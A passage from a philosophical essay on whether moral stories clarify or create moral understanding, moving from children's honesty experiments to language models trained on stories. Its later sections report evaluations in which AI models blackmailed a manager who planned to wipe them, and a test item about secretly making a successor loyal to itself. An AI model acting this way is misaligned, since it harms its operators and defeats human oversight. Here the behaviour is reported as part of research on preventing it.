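Children might also learn from a story without being able to say what they learned, so researchers can also look at how they behave. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, gave 268 Canadian children aged three to seven a chance to cheat. An experimenter put a toy behind each child, told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 peeked. The experimenter then returned, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

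Some children heard "Pinocchio", and others heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" in a version where the wolf eats the boy. Neither story made the children who had peeked significantly more honest than "The Tortoise and the Hare", which is not about lying. The researchers had expected the boy's death to impress at least the older children. The only story that worked was "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", which reduced lying by about 18%. In it, George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. When the researchers read 60 more children a version in which George lies and his father finds out and takes away his axe, the effect disappeared.

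This experiment does not clearly show either clarification or acquisition. Children who heard the original version may have acquired a new belief, that adults are pleased when someone owns up, but this is closer to prudence than to morality. Or the story may have reminded them of a value they already held, which would be closer to what Carroll describes. The experimenter waited until after reading the story to ask the children whether it was all right to lie, so we cannot tell whether any of them had changed their minds.

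The story alone may not have made the difference. The experimenter told children who had heard about George to be like him, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. An instruction to copy somebody may be easier to obey than an instruction not to. Lee and colleagues note that they measured only the story's immediate effect, and say that future studies should test the story on its own.

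Later studies partly support this. *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* reports that stories about the good results of honesty made children aged seven to ten more honest but had no significant effect on eleven-year-olds. Stories about the bad results of lying did not help at any of these ages. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing findings as "limited and mixed". The contrast between praise and punishment looks fairly robust, but it concerns what motivates children, not what they understand. Eleven-year-olds presumably understand honesty better than seven-year-olds do, and may just care less about a parent's approval.

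### Carroll on *Cinderella*

Young children seldom read or hear stories without an adult. Carroll discusses *Cinderella* and children's books of virtues, where an adult guides the child in applying words for character traits. A father might ask his daughter whether the stepsisters are being kind. He might add that they are vain and, when she asks what that means, point out how long they spend admiring themselves. The characters form a very simple virtue wheel, and she can practise applying these words to them before she applies the words to her friends.

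Whether this is clarification depends on which word she is learning. Suppose she is four and already says "mean" when her brother snatches her toys, but has never thought of using it for people who go to a ball and leave someone else at home to do the sweeping. If she agrees at once when her father asks whether that was mean, she has learned that a concept she already had covers more than she realised. She is in the same position as Jones's Peter when he recognises a subtler case of sexism.

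"Vain" may be different. If she had never grouped together people who think too much of their looks, her father is giving her a new concept, with the stepsisters as its first examples. She has acquired it, according to the test of how she sorted cases before and after the story.

Socrates also teaches a word in the *Meno*, when he tells the boy that experts call the line Socrates has drawn the diagonal. The boy could have managed without the name because he could see the line, but vanity is harder to see. Cinderella's stepsisters are also noisy, rich and cruel, and without some help the girl hearing the story might think "vain" meant any of these.

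A clarificationist could object that the girl got the concept from her father, not the story, since he could have taught her the word by pointing at the neighbours. But the neighbours are probably not vain enough to make good examples, while the stepsisters' vanity is so exaggerated that a child can hardly miss it once somebody has pointed it out. The father and the story both contribute, and either alone might not have been enough.

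The child also depends on her father's judgment, because she is too young to look for a second opinion. If he tells her that Cinderella is good because she never complains, she may learn that good girls put up with ill-treatment. Walker and Lombrozo's results suggest that he should at least ask her why Cinderella is sad, and not only tell her what to think.

Carroll can accept that some of this is acquisition, because he says only that fiction typically clarifies, and most of the readers he discusses are adults. But those adults may have acquired some of the moral concepts they bring to Jane Austen from being read stories like this one when they were four. Clarificationism could therefore be true of their reading now without having been true of it then. Even so, the girl brings some moral sense to the story, because she already minds how the stepsisters treat Cinderella.

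## Whether a learner with no moral understanding could begin from stories

In the Gospel of Luke, a lawyer who knows he should love his neighbour asks Jesus who his neighbour is. Jesus tells him about a traveller whom robbers leave half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite see him and walk past. Then a Samaritan, from a group the lawyer's people despised, bandages the man's wounds and pays an innkeeper to look after him. Jesus asks which of the three was a neighbour to the traveller, and the lawyer answers that it was the one who showed mercy.

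The parable of the Good Samaritan is an excellent example of Carroll's view. The lawyer already had the principle and was capable of pity, and the story led him to see that the principle covers foreigners. But another listener might follow the plot well and have no moral understanding at all. She would gather that two men kept walking and a third stopped, but if Jesus asked her who had behaved well, she would have no basis for an answer.

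This suggests a simple argument against Clarificationism. A storyteller can clarify only the moral understanding a listener already has, and this listener has none. So if she learns any morality from stories, she must acquire it. The argument also applies to other people, because everyone's moral understanding began at some point. If stories contributed to that beginning, they do more than clarify.

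Carroll says only that fiction typically clarifies, so he could reply that people get their first moral understanding from parents and playmates and meet stories later. The argument therefore limits Clarificationism without refuting it. It favours acquisition accounts only if they can explain how this listener could learn, and they also require her to bring a good deal to the story.

### What the rival accounts need from her

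The learner has to trust the author if he is to be her informant. Children seem to have plenty of trust. Moll (2020) argues that they recognise their teachers as setting the standards for judging their own behaviour. According to Rottman et al. (2020), children defer to adults mainly where they have no prior knowledge, and are more likely to reject a claim that contradicts what they already believe. So a learner with no moral beliefs might be the easiest to teach and to mislead.

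Experimental evidence suggests that children can acquire moral beliefs this way. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) asked seven-year-olds about unfamiliar and apparently harmless things that aliens did to their own bodies or to nature. Children were more likely to call an act wrong after hearing an adult express disgust or anger about it, and hearing a principle against it had an even stronger effect. Exposing them to a disgusting smell did not have this effect. The children still held the new beliefs three months later.

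However, these children already knew what "wrong" meant. When the experimenters asked them to explain their judgments, they often said that the act was bad for somebody, whatever the adult had told them. They seem to have taken the verdict on trust and then supplied a reason of their own. They also heard direct statements, not stories, so the experiment supports learning from testimony more than learning from fiction.

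Kivy's proposal that readers test a story's claims requires them to have moral evidence. The listener could test the hypothesis that people should help injured strangers. She might discover that injured strangers recover more often when somebody helps them. But this finding supports the hypothesis only if she thinks it matters whether they recover. Styron's reader was in a much better position, since she could already see that the manager had wronged her colleague.

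On Brick's view, emotions acquaint readers with moral facts only if those emotions suit the situation, and the listener may feel nothing for the man by the road. On the remaining accounts, readers gain concepts or ways of seeing, but they must build on concepts they already have. People who learned about gaslighting from Hamilton's play, for example, already understood deception and control.

### Three ways of starting with nothing

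A learner might have no moral understanding because she lacks moral beliefs, moral concepts, or the capacity to care about anyone. How well each account works depends on which of these she lacks.

| Account | No moral beliefs, but concepts and care | No moral concepts, but care | No capacity to care, but concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Works if her concepts and feelings yield a first verdict | Has only her feelings to work on | Can sharpen her classification of acts |
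| Author as informant | Works if she trusts the author | Gives her words she cannot yet understand | Gives her true beliefs that may not move her |
| Stories as hypotheses | Works only if her own reactions count as evidence | Fails, because she cannot state the hypothesis | Lets her test what other people will condemn |
| Emotion as acquaintance | Works | Lets her feel what matters before she can name it | Fails |
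| New concepts | Works | Works only if first moral concepts can come from non-moral ones | Gives her a way of sorting acts, but no reason to mind |

A learner who lacks only moral beliefs is the easiest to help. If she has the concept of cruelty and minds when people suffer, the story of the Samaritan may lead her to judge for the first time that leaving an injured man in the road is cruel. Carroll counts concepts and emotional dispositions as part of the moral stock, so he can call this clarification even though she had no moral beliefs before.

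Probably no one is in quite this position, because people learn what "cruel" means partly by learning that certain acts are cruel. But a person can easily lack beliefs about one area of life, as the seven-year-olds did about the aliens.

A learner who cannot care about other people raises a different problem. An intelligent psychopath, or perhaps a machine, might judge that the priest acted wrongly because he could have saved a man with little sacrifice, and might judge a swimmer who ignores a drowning child in the same way. Such a learner would have many of the abilities on Hills's list, and could improve them by reading more stories, but might still walk past the traveller.

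Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths make moral judgments at all. Motivational internalists think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat inclined to avoid it. On their view, psychopaths use "wrong" much as atheists use "blasphemous", to report what other people condemn. Externalists think psychopaths can know that an act is wrong and not care. If externalists are right, stories could give psychopaths moral knowledge, but hardly the kind of moral improvement that most defenders of fiction have in mind.

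### Learning a first moral concept

A learner without moral concepts faces a problem from Plato's *Meno*. When Socrates says that he does not know what virtue is and would like to find out, Meno asks how he can look for something if he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: people cannot search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for.

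In most searches, the searcher already has some description of what she is looking for. At a railway station, a woman can recognise a cousin she has never seen if she knows that he is tall and will be carrying a cello. The lawyer who heard the parable of the Good Samaritan was in a similar position, because he already knew that neighbours are people one should love. A listener with no moral understanding has no such description. She would hear that the Samaritan came last, rode an animal, carried oil and wine, and stopped, but she could not tell which of these facts was the point of the story.

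Yet Meno's problem concerns people who set out to find something. Babies learn their first language without looking for it, because other people talk to them and respond to what they say. Similarly, somebody could tell the listener "stopping was right" and correct her when she called owning a donkey "right". Socrates himself answers Meno with a geometry lesson, but the boy he teaches already knows what a square is.

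The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even teaching would not give her a wholly new concept. The version below slightly simplifies the wording of teaching notes from the University of Warwick, which set out his argument as the psychologist Susan Carey presents it.

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and testing them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses about a new concept only by combining concepts she already has.
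3. A primitive concept cannot be put together from other concepts.
4. So nobody can learn a primitive concept, and people must be born with any they have.
5. The concepts that single words express are primitive.
6. So people are born with them.

Suppose the listener tries to learn what "wrong" means. She might guess that it applies to whatever makes people shout, but people also shout at football matches. To guess correctly, she would have to think that it applies to wrong acts, and she could not think this without already having the concept. She could avoid this difficulty if "wrong" could be defined in non-moral terms, but many philosophers since G. E. Moore have thought that basic moral concepts have no such definition.

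If Fodor is right, everyone who has the concept of wrongness was born with it, and the most a storyteller could do is bring it into use. That would fit Carroll's view well. But the conclusion is hard to believe when applied generally because, as Carey (2014) points out, it would make innate virtually all of the more than 500,000 concepts that the *Oxford English Dictionary* expresses in words with no smaller meaningful parts.

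Carey replies that a concept with no definition need not be innate. People can learn some such concepts through what she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is number. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. Over many months, the child learns to use "one" for single things, then "two" for pairs and "three" for threes, which she can tell apart by looking. Eventually she notices that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it, and works out what "five" and "six" must mean. The words began as placeholders and gained their meaning partly from their places in the list.

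Critics object that to notice this pattern, a child must already be able to think about "one more", and so she uses the concept she was supposed to be learning. The objection has some force, but it shows at most that the child needs some numerical ability, not that she already had the concept of six.

Something similar might happen with moral words. A small child hears about a wicked witch, a wicked stepmother and a wicked wolf. At first "wicked" may mean little more to her than whoever comes to harm at the end. Then she notices that the wicked characters also frighten and hurt the ones she likes, and that her mother uses the same word when an older boy locks a cat in a shed. Gradually she starts to use it for people who enjoy doing harm, even in stories where they win.

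Carey's example is about number, so applying it to morality is speculative, but it suggests what moral bootstrapping would require. Just as a child learning to count can already tell two things from three by looking, a child learning "wicked" already likes some characters and is upset when the wolf hurts them. Without these feelings, she might only ever learn that wicked people are the ones who lose. So bootstrapping could help a learner who has no moral concepts, as long as she can care about the characters.

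### Plato and Aristotle on learning before reasons

Plato thought that stories have some of their most important effects before children can reason about them. In Books II and III of the *Republic*, Socrates plans the education of the guardians of an ideal city. He begins with stories because the young are easy to mould and what they hear first is hard to remove. He would therefore ban Hesiod's tale of Cronus castrating his father Uranus, since a boy who heard it might think there was nothing shocking in harming his own father. He would ban it even if it had a hidden meaning, because a child cannot tell what is allegory.

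Socrates says that a child raised on the right stories and music will come to love what is fine and hate what is shameful while he is still too young to understand why. When he later learns the reasons, he will welcome them because they are familiar. This describes acquisition followed by something close to clarification. The child's likes and dislikes change, and his beliefs about what is fine develop from them, without his evaluating a claim or drawing a conclusion from beliefs he already has.

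Plato's account doesn't require the child to have any moral beliefs or concepts, but it does assume that he enjoys stories and wants to be like the heroes. It also explains how stories shape him better than it explains how he comes to know anything. A child whose city tells him bad stories will love and hate the wrong things just as sincerely. Plato relies on wise rulers to choose the stories, but even these rulers are supposed to spread a myth that the gods mixed gold into some citizens and bronze or iron into others, so that everyone will accept their place.

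Aristotle puts more weight on action. Burnyeat's (1980) *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* explains why Aristotle thought that only people with a good upbringing could benefit from lectures on ethics. The lecturer explains why certain actions are noble, which helps only those who already know that they are. They gain that knowledge through habituation, which means doing noble and just things until they come to value them.

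Burnyeat adds that being told is only a beginning. He thinks a pupil might believe her teacher that sharing is noble, but she has not learned it for herself until she enjoys sharing because it is noble. This counts against the idea that a listener could get her first moral knowledge simply by trusting a storyteller. She would have a true belief about the Samaritan, but on this account she would not have learned it for herself, and so could make little use of an explanation of why he was right.

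Habituation requires practice, and a child who only listens to a story does not practise sharing or rescuing. But children also act out what they hear, and *The ethics of narrative art* notes that Aristotle considered imitation natural to them and a way they learn. A girl who plays the Samaritan with her brother as the traveller practises the actions of helping, and she may enjoy being the one who helps. Whether she comes to enjoy it because it is noble or because she likes playing with the bandages will depend on much besides the story.

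Both philosophers therefore describe a learner who has feelings but lacks reasons. Aristotle's learner must be able to take pleasure in a good action and feel ashamed of a bad one, and habituation directs these feelings to the right objects. Neither philosopher explains how someone with no such feelings could begin.

### Do humans ever start empty?

For twenty years, psychologists have studied whether babies respond to kindness and unkindness before anyone could have taught them to. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Another shape, the helper, pushed it up from behind, and a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds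 chose the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. The researchers suggested that this capacity to assess others may be the foundation of moral thought.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association* offers a much simpler explanation, based on conspicuous events that accompanied the helping and hindering. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, so infants may have liked the helper because they liked the bouncing.

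A larger problem arose when Lucca and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment, as they report in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of those 567, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what one would expect if they had chosen at random.

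This result is one of many, so it does not settle the matter. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The estimate did not vary much with the infants' age. But larger studies found smaller effects, so the true figure may well be lower. Results also differed depending on whether infants watched a live show or a film, which might explain some of the disagreement between studies. A modest preference seems more likely than none, but it is much weaker than the 2007 experiment suggested.

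The youngest subjects so far were five days old. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed them films of one ball helping another by pushing it up a slope or hindering it by pushing it down. The newborns looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helping. They showed no such preference when the pushed ball was an inert object. In a repetition with 18 more newborns, 14 again looked longer at the helping. These are small groups, and a baby who looks longer at something does not necessarily approve of it. Geraci and colleagues say it remains an open question whether infants' earliest responses are moral.

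Infants' preferences would be of little help with stories in any case. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found that 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. When a puppet acted out of character once in five times, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Most interesting characters in fiction act out of character more often than that. Infants also may not be judging character. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* considers the possibility that a baby who sees one puppet help another concludes that the two are close, not that the helper is nice.

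The evidence that humans start with some capacity to care is a little more direct. Geraci and colleagues mention studies in which newborns became more distressed at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own. Some psychologists call this a primitive form of empathy. It is much simpler than pity for a stranger on the road, but parents could build on it.

No experiment with infants shows that they have moral beliefs or the concept of wrongness. But children could acquire both before they hear their first story. Vanello (2024) quotes the psychologist Audun Dahl, who observes that most infants hit, kick or bite other people in their second year. They learn that this hurts and that others object, usually well before they can follow a plot. Lewin (2020), in *Between horror and boredom*, treats dealings with family, friends and teachers as arguably the primary setting for moral development.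 So an ordinary child who is old enough to listen to a story probably already has some moral understanding.

### The staged view

A natural compromise is that stories first help to form a child's moral understanding and later clarify it. Plato's account of the guardians' education is an early version. *Tell me how you read* (van der Nest, 2010), a thesis about children of roughly seven to fourteen, gives a modern one. On this account, children first learn rules and patterns of behaviour from adults, through repetition and imitation, and from examples that often include fictional characters. This gives them basic concepts of right and wrong. Later they assess what they have learned, and keep, adapt or discard it for their own reasons.

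The staged view explains why both sides of the dispute have good examples. Carroll's readers are mostly adults who already have a moral understanding to clarify, while the girl who learns "vain" from *Cinderella* is still forming hers. The view also fits van der Nest's account of growing up in a family that set strong examples but laid down few rules. When asked for the reasons behind a moral conviction, van der Nest tends to think first of a story.

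But even this testimony suggests that the stories were not the only influence. The family's example came first, and a child who had seen her parents act kindly would recognise kindness in a book. We cannot easily isolate what the books contributed, because the adults who raise children on stories also feed, scold and comfort them. The experiments on whether children find the intended moral give little support to the view that stories play a large part in the first stage.

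The stages also overlap. The girl who agrees that the stepsisters are mean is clarifying a concept at four, and a reader of *Maurice* could acquire an ideal at fifty. A defender could say that the stages apply to each concept separately, so a person may be refining her idea of fairness while still acquiring her idea of vanity. This is more plausible, but it amounts to little more than the undisputed claim that people must acquire a concept before they can refine it.

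The most serious weakness is in the later assessment. A child who grew up on stories in which Samaritans are dirty and treacherous will judge new stories partly by that standard, and may think the lawyer's answer absurd. Losing a check on bad stories is worse here than it was for adult readers, because the bad stories helped form the judgment needed to recognize them as bad. Van der Nest would teach children to immerse themselves in a story while staying aware of its moral side, partly so that they do not take its claims out of context, but admits that this gives only minimal protection.

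Children can reject what bad stories teach if they have another basis for judgment. Dahl thinks that they construct principles of their own, which sometimes conflict with what adults tell them. A boy who has heard only bad things about Samaritans may fall off a wall and be helped up by one. He can treat this as evidence against the stories only because he did not learn everything from them.

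## Machines taught moral norms through stories

Researchers can train a machine on stories alone, which would be impossible with a child. They can also train copies of the machine on different stories and compare the results. In practice, most machines that have learned from moral stories had already processed an enormous amount of other text.

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so a network meant to write English at first produces gibberish. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word and adjusts the weights to make the actual word more likely. After training on billions of words, the network is called a pretrained language model. Its training text includes novels, sermons, court reports and household arguments, so the model can usually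 generate an explanation of why stealing is wrong. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

A network with random weights starts with no moral beliefs, no moral concepts and no capacity to care. A pretrained model is more like Carroll's reader, because it has already learned a great deal of moral talk before it processes a new story, whether or not this amounts to moral understanding.

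Good conduct is weak evidence of such understanding. A vending machine gives correct change more reliably than Hills's shopkeeper but has no understanding of honesty. Similarly, a network that behaves well in a test may have learned only which outputs its training favoured. Correct verdicts on unfamiliar cases, with reasons that fit them, would be better evidence, though they would not show that the machine cares.

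### Rewards from stories

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to fetch a prescription, and rewards it only for coming back with the medicine. The reward is a number that makes the preceding actions more likely in future. The quickest way to get it may be to steal the medicine. The engineer could penalise theft, but she would also have to think of queue-jumping, threats and everything else customers know not to do.

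Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, proposed getting this knowledge from stories. They hypothesised that a machine able to read and understand stories could learn "the values tacitly held by the culture" that produced them. Their own system, Quixote, was much more limited. It builds an agent's rewards from a set of example stories, as Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl explain in *Learning from Stories*. If people describe going to the pharmacy, waiting in line and paying, the agent is rewarded for doing what the protagonist does. The researchers tested this in a simple simulation called Pharmacy World. In Georgia Tech's announcement, Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning.

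The agent acquires a tendency to queue that it lacked before, but it acquires only conduct. The same method would have taught it to rob the pharmacy if the storytellers had described robberies, and nothing in its rewards would lead it to queue at a bus stop. Aristotle's pupil also begins by doing the right thing without knowing why, but he is supposed to end up valuing it for its own sake.

### Goofus and Gallant

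Since the 1940s, the American children's magazine *Highlights* has published a comic strip about two boys. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, often in the same situation, so the pair form about the simplest possible virtue wheel. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from the strips and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained networks on half of the sentences to tell Gallant's actions from Goofus's, and tested the networks on the other half.

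They also tested the networks on events from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of story plots, and from fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. In the table, a correlation of 0 means a network's labels were no better than chance, and 1 means they were all correct.

| Network | Accuracy on new comic sentences | Correlation on *Plotto* | Correlation on science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, trained on the comics | 69% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
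| DPCNN, trained on the comics | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| BERT, pretrained only | 61% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| XLNet, pretrained only | 61% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| BERT, pretrained and trained on the comics | 91% | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| XLNet, pretrained and trained on the comics | 85% | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The first two networks were not pretrained language models, but the Bi-LSTM used ready-made word vectors, which give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, and the DPCNN used features from unlabelled text. Both learned to sort the comics moderately well, but this hardly helped them with other stories. Pretraining alone did not help much either. Only the networks that were both pretrained and trained on the comics could sort events from other stories, and even they made many mistakes. BERT's accuracy on *Plotto* was 74%, but the published figures imply that about three quarters of those events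 had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done as well.

This looks like acquisition in the first two networks and more like clarification in BERT and XLNet. About 700 sentences are too few to teach a network what lying, sharing and stealing have in common with other good and bad behaviour, so BERT must have learned much of this in pretraining. Its low score before the comics is consistent with this, because nobody had yet trained it to use the two labels. It was perhaps like a foreigner who knows what rudeness is but needs a few examples to learn the English word.

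However, the labels may not have been moral. Frazier and colleagues asked the people who labelled the other events to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in context, and a villain's cruelty is seldom surprising. On the comics, BERT also agreed with the magazine more often than 20 human participants, who agreed with it 82% of the time. BERT may have learned the magazine's standards, or even its phrasing, better than it learned how to behave.

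The researchers point out that swapping the labels would train a network to approve of Goofus. The network would have no basis for rejecting the swapped labels, because it processes them only as numbers. A child told that Goofus is good could at least notice that he makes other children cry.

Labels also don't explain why an action is right or wrong. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, tried to supply reasons by matching each action to a principle it upholds or violates, chosen from a list of 27. They first recruited 150 people to choose the principles for 400 examples, but the choices often differed, partly because one action can fall under several principles. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose and explain the principles, and had people check its choices. A network trained on these labels would come closer to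 learning why Goofus is wrong, but the reasons would come from a model already trained on a great deal of moral talk.

### Millions of fables

A better test of acquisition would use a network trained only on moral stories, and there are now enough of them to train one. *TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2025) describes three million English fables that a pretrained model wrote for about $405. Each prompt specified a character, a trait, a setting, a conflict, an outcome and a moral, with a hundred options for each. For example, a greedy fox in a forest might lose his food to a trick and learn to share. Characters who steal or deceive almost always suffer for it.

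Nadăș, Dioșan and Pișcoran (2026), in *TF3-RO-50M*, then trained a small network from random weights on about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Romanian translations of the fables. Its training data closely resembles the experience of the listener who has heard nothing but stories. The researchers wanted a compact model that writes good Romanian, so they tested its grammar, fluency and coherence, and it did well. They did not test whether it could tell good behaviour from bad.

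Writing fluent fables would not show that a network understands the moral terms in them. A network trained on thousands of stories in which greedy foxes come to harm can predict that the next greedy fox will too, and that the story will end with a sentence about sharing. It could do this even if it treated "greedy" as meaning only "about to lose something". Nadăș and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the English fables might be unable to handle subtle or modern moral problems, such as whether to report a friend who is working illegally.

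Even pretrained models may recognise a moral without working it out. *MORABLES* (2025) tested language models on traditional fables and their morals, and found that only the largest did well. Altered versions of the tests showed that even the largest models relied partly on memory and on the position of the answers. Models have improved since then, but famous fables are still a poor test because models have been trained on many copies of them, along with their morals, and newly written fables would be better.

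### Stories about admirable AIs

Researchers have tested language models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, which reveals that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports on attempts by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to prevent this.

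The models that blackmailed Kyle already had the concept of blackmail. In a sample of typical reasoning, one wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but that its goal was too important to give up. So there was little point in teaching that model what blackmail is or that people disapprove of it.

Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Pretraining text contains a lot of science fiction in which AIs turn on people. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Its safety training seems to have taught it to behave well mainly as the character called Claude, and more in chats than in tasks where it acts by itself.

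The researchers had a pretrained model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios. The researchers trained a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) on the stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with one trained only on the chat transcripts. In other experiments, they used documents that discuss the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts.

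| Added training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million tokens of stories | No stories | Significantly less misaligned behaviour |
| Constitution documents and stories | Neither | Blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% |
| About 12,000 stories (30 million tokens), added to the earlier document sets | The earlier sets alone | Blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3 |

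The second row shows the largest reported effect, a reduction of more than threefold, but it combines stories with documents. The first row shows that stories can help without the documents. The third suggests that adding stories to the documents helps further, though it does not show that stories work better than more documents would have. Blackmail also became rarer as the researchers used more constitution documents, up to 350 million tokens, so some of the extra benefit might have come from extra text of any kind. At least one of the large document sets already included some stories. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on an additional 30 million tokens of stories and another copy on an additional 30 million tokens of new documents.

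Unlike the earlier ones, the 12,000 stories also described the AI's inner life. Characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator explained what they felt and why they made their decisions. Kutasov and colleagues believe this emphasis on psychological health matters, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

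### Reasons and whole characters

Another of Anthropic's experiments bears on the difference between knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why, though it used chat transcripts rather than fiction. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI thinking carefully about its values, it fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried transcripts in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these worked about as well as 85 million tokens of the best temptation transcripts.

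This fits Hills's account quite well, since the model that had practised giving advice behaved better when it faced dilemmas itself. It also helps explain why stories might be useful, since a narrator can give a character's reasons along with her actions. But the model's behaviour is limited evidence of understanding, because it may have learned that text containing careful ethical reasoning seldom ends in blackmail, and then produced both the reasoning and the ending.

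Kutasov and colleagues give another reason why the constitution documents should help. If a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on some of Claude's traits may bring out the rest. Similarly, a reader who sees a character return a lost wallet in chapter one might expect him to be faithful in chapter ten. Real people may be less consistent, but a language model learns about people from writing, where virtues often appear together.

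There is some evidence for this explanation. The stories and documents reduced blackmail even though they weren't about it, and models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to behave better. But perhaps the models merely came to expect AIs in dramatic situations to behave well, a simpler explanation that would cover much of the same evidence. The researchers also tried documents claiming that an AI with one of the constitution's traits has the others too. If models learn characters as wholes, we might expect these to work especially well, but the most effective documents were those that imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution freely.

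The trained models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. They had learned about a character without fully taking on the role. A researcher could test the explanation more directly by inventing two AI characters, one honest and cautious, the other honest and reckless. The researcher would describe a different character to each of two copies of a model, train both copies only on honesty, and see whether the copy told about the cautious character became more cautious than the other.

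The stories look more like clarification than acquisition. A pretrained model could write them when given the constitution, so the trained models had probably met most of the moral ideas already. Training seems to have changed whether they applied those ideas to an AI in a difficult situation. Joan, the reader who blamed herself for her letters after reading *The Remains of the Day*, made a similar connection. The constitution documents involve more acquisition, because they contain new information about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like. Kutasov and colleagues call this knowledge they want to teach, and found that models learned it better from documents than from conversations.

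### What AIs learn from text about AIs

Anthropic started with models that had finished pretraining, whereas Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, started from random weights. They trained networks with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the networks, they added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either well or badly. Some were science fiction or film plots, and others were news articles, research papers and textbook chapters.

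They then asked each network what it would do as an AI assistant in thousands of situations, each with one good and one bad answer. For instance, it might have to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the network itself. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in training | Bad answers, first set | Bad answers, second set |
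|---|---|---|
| What is normally on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second set matters most because it shows that the good examples affected answers about situations the examples did not cover. Part of the benefit remained after later training. When all the networks had received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the network trained with good examples gave bad answers to the first set 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the network trained with ordinary text.

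Although these networks began with random weights, they are not examples of learners who got their morality from stories, because all of them had also read hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, including praise and blame of people. Even the network that had read little about AI must have read about thousands of people who lied to keep their jobs and others who condemned them for it. It still gave the bad answer 31% of the time on the first set, so moral talk about people does not seem to carry over automatically to AIs. The added documents made that connection, which Carroll could call applying a familiar principle to a new kind of case.

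They also taught the networks something more like a fact. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A person can correctly predict that vicars will refuse bribes without having any view about bribery. Similarly, the networks may have learned that AI assistants let people shut them down, without having any view about whether they should. This would be a new belief about AIs, and useful to their developers, but not moral knowledge.

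The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, so the networks did not just copy whatever they read. A clarificationist might say that the good examples agreed with most of what the networks had already absorbed. But timing also mattered, since bad examples did more harm when they came late in training. Good examples were effective even in the last 1% of training. We would expect this if stories worked best on a learner who already had a good deal of moral understanding, as the staged view holds. It would also happen if networks gave more weight to whatever they had processed most recently.

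### Stories that make judgment worse

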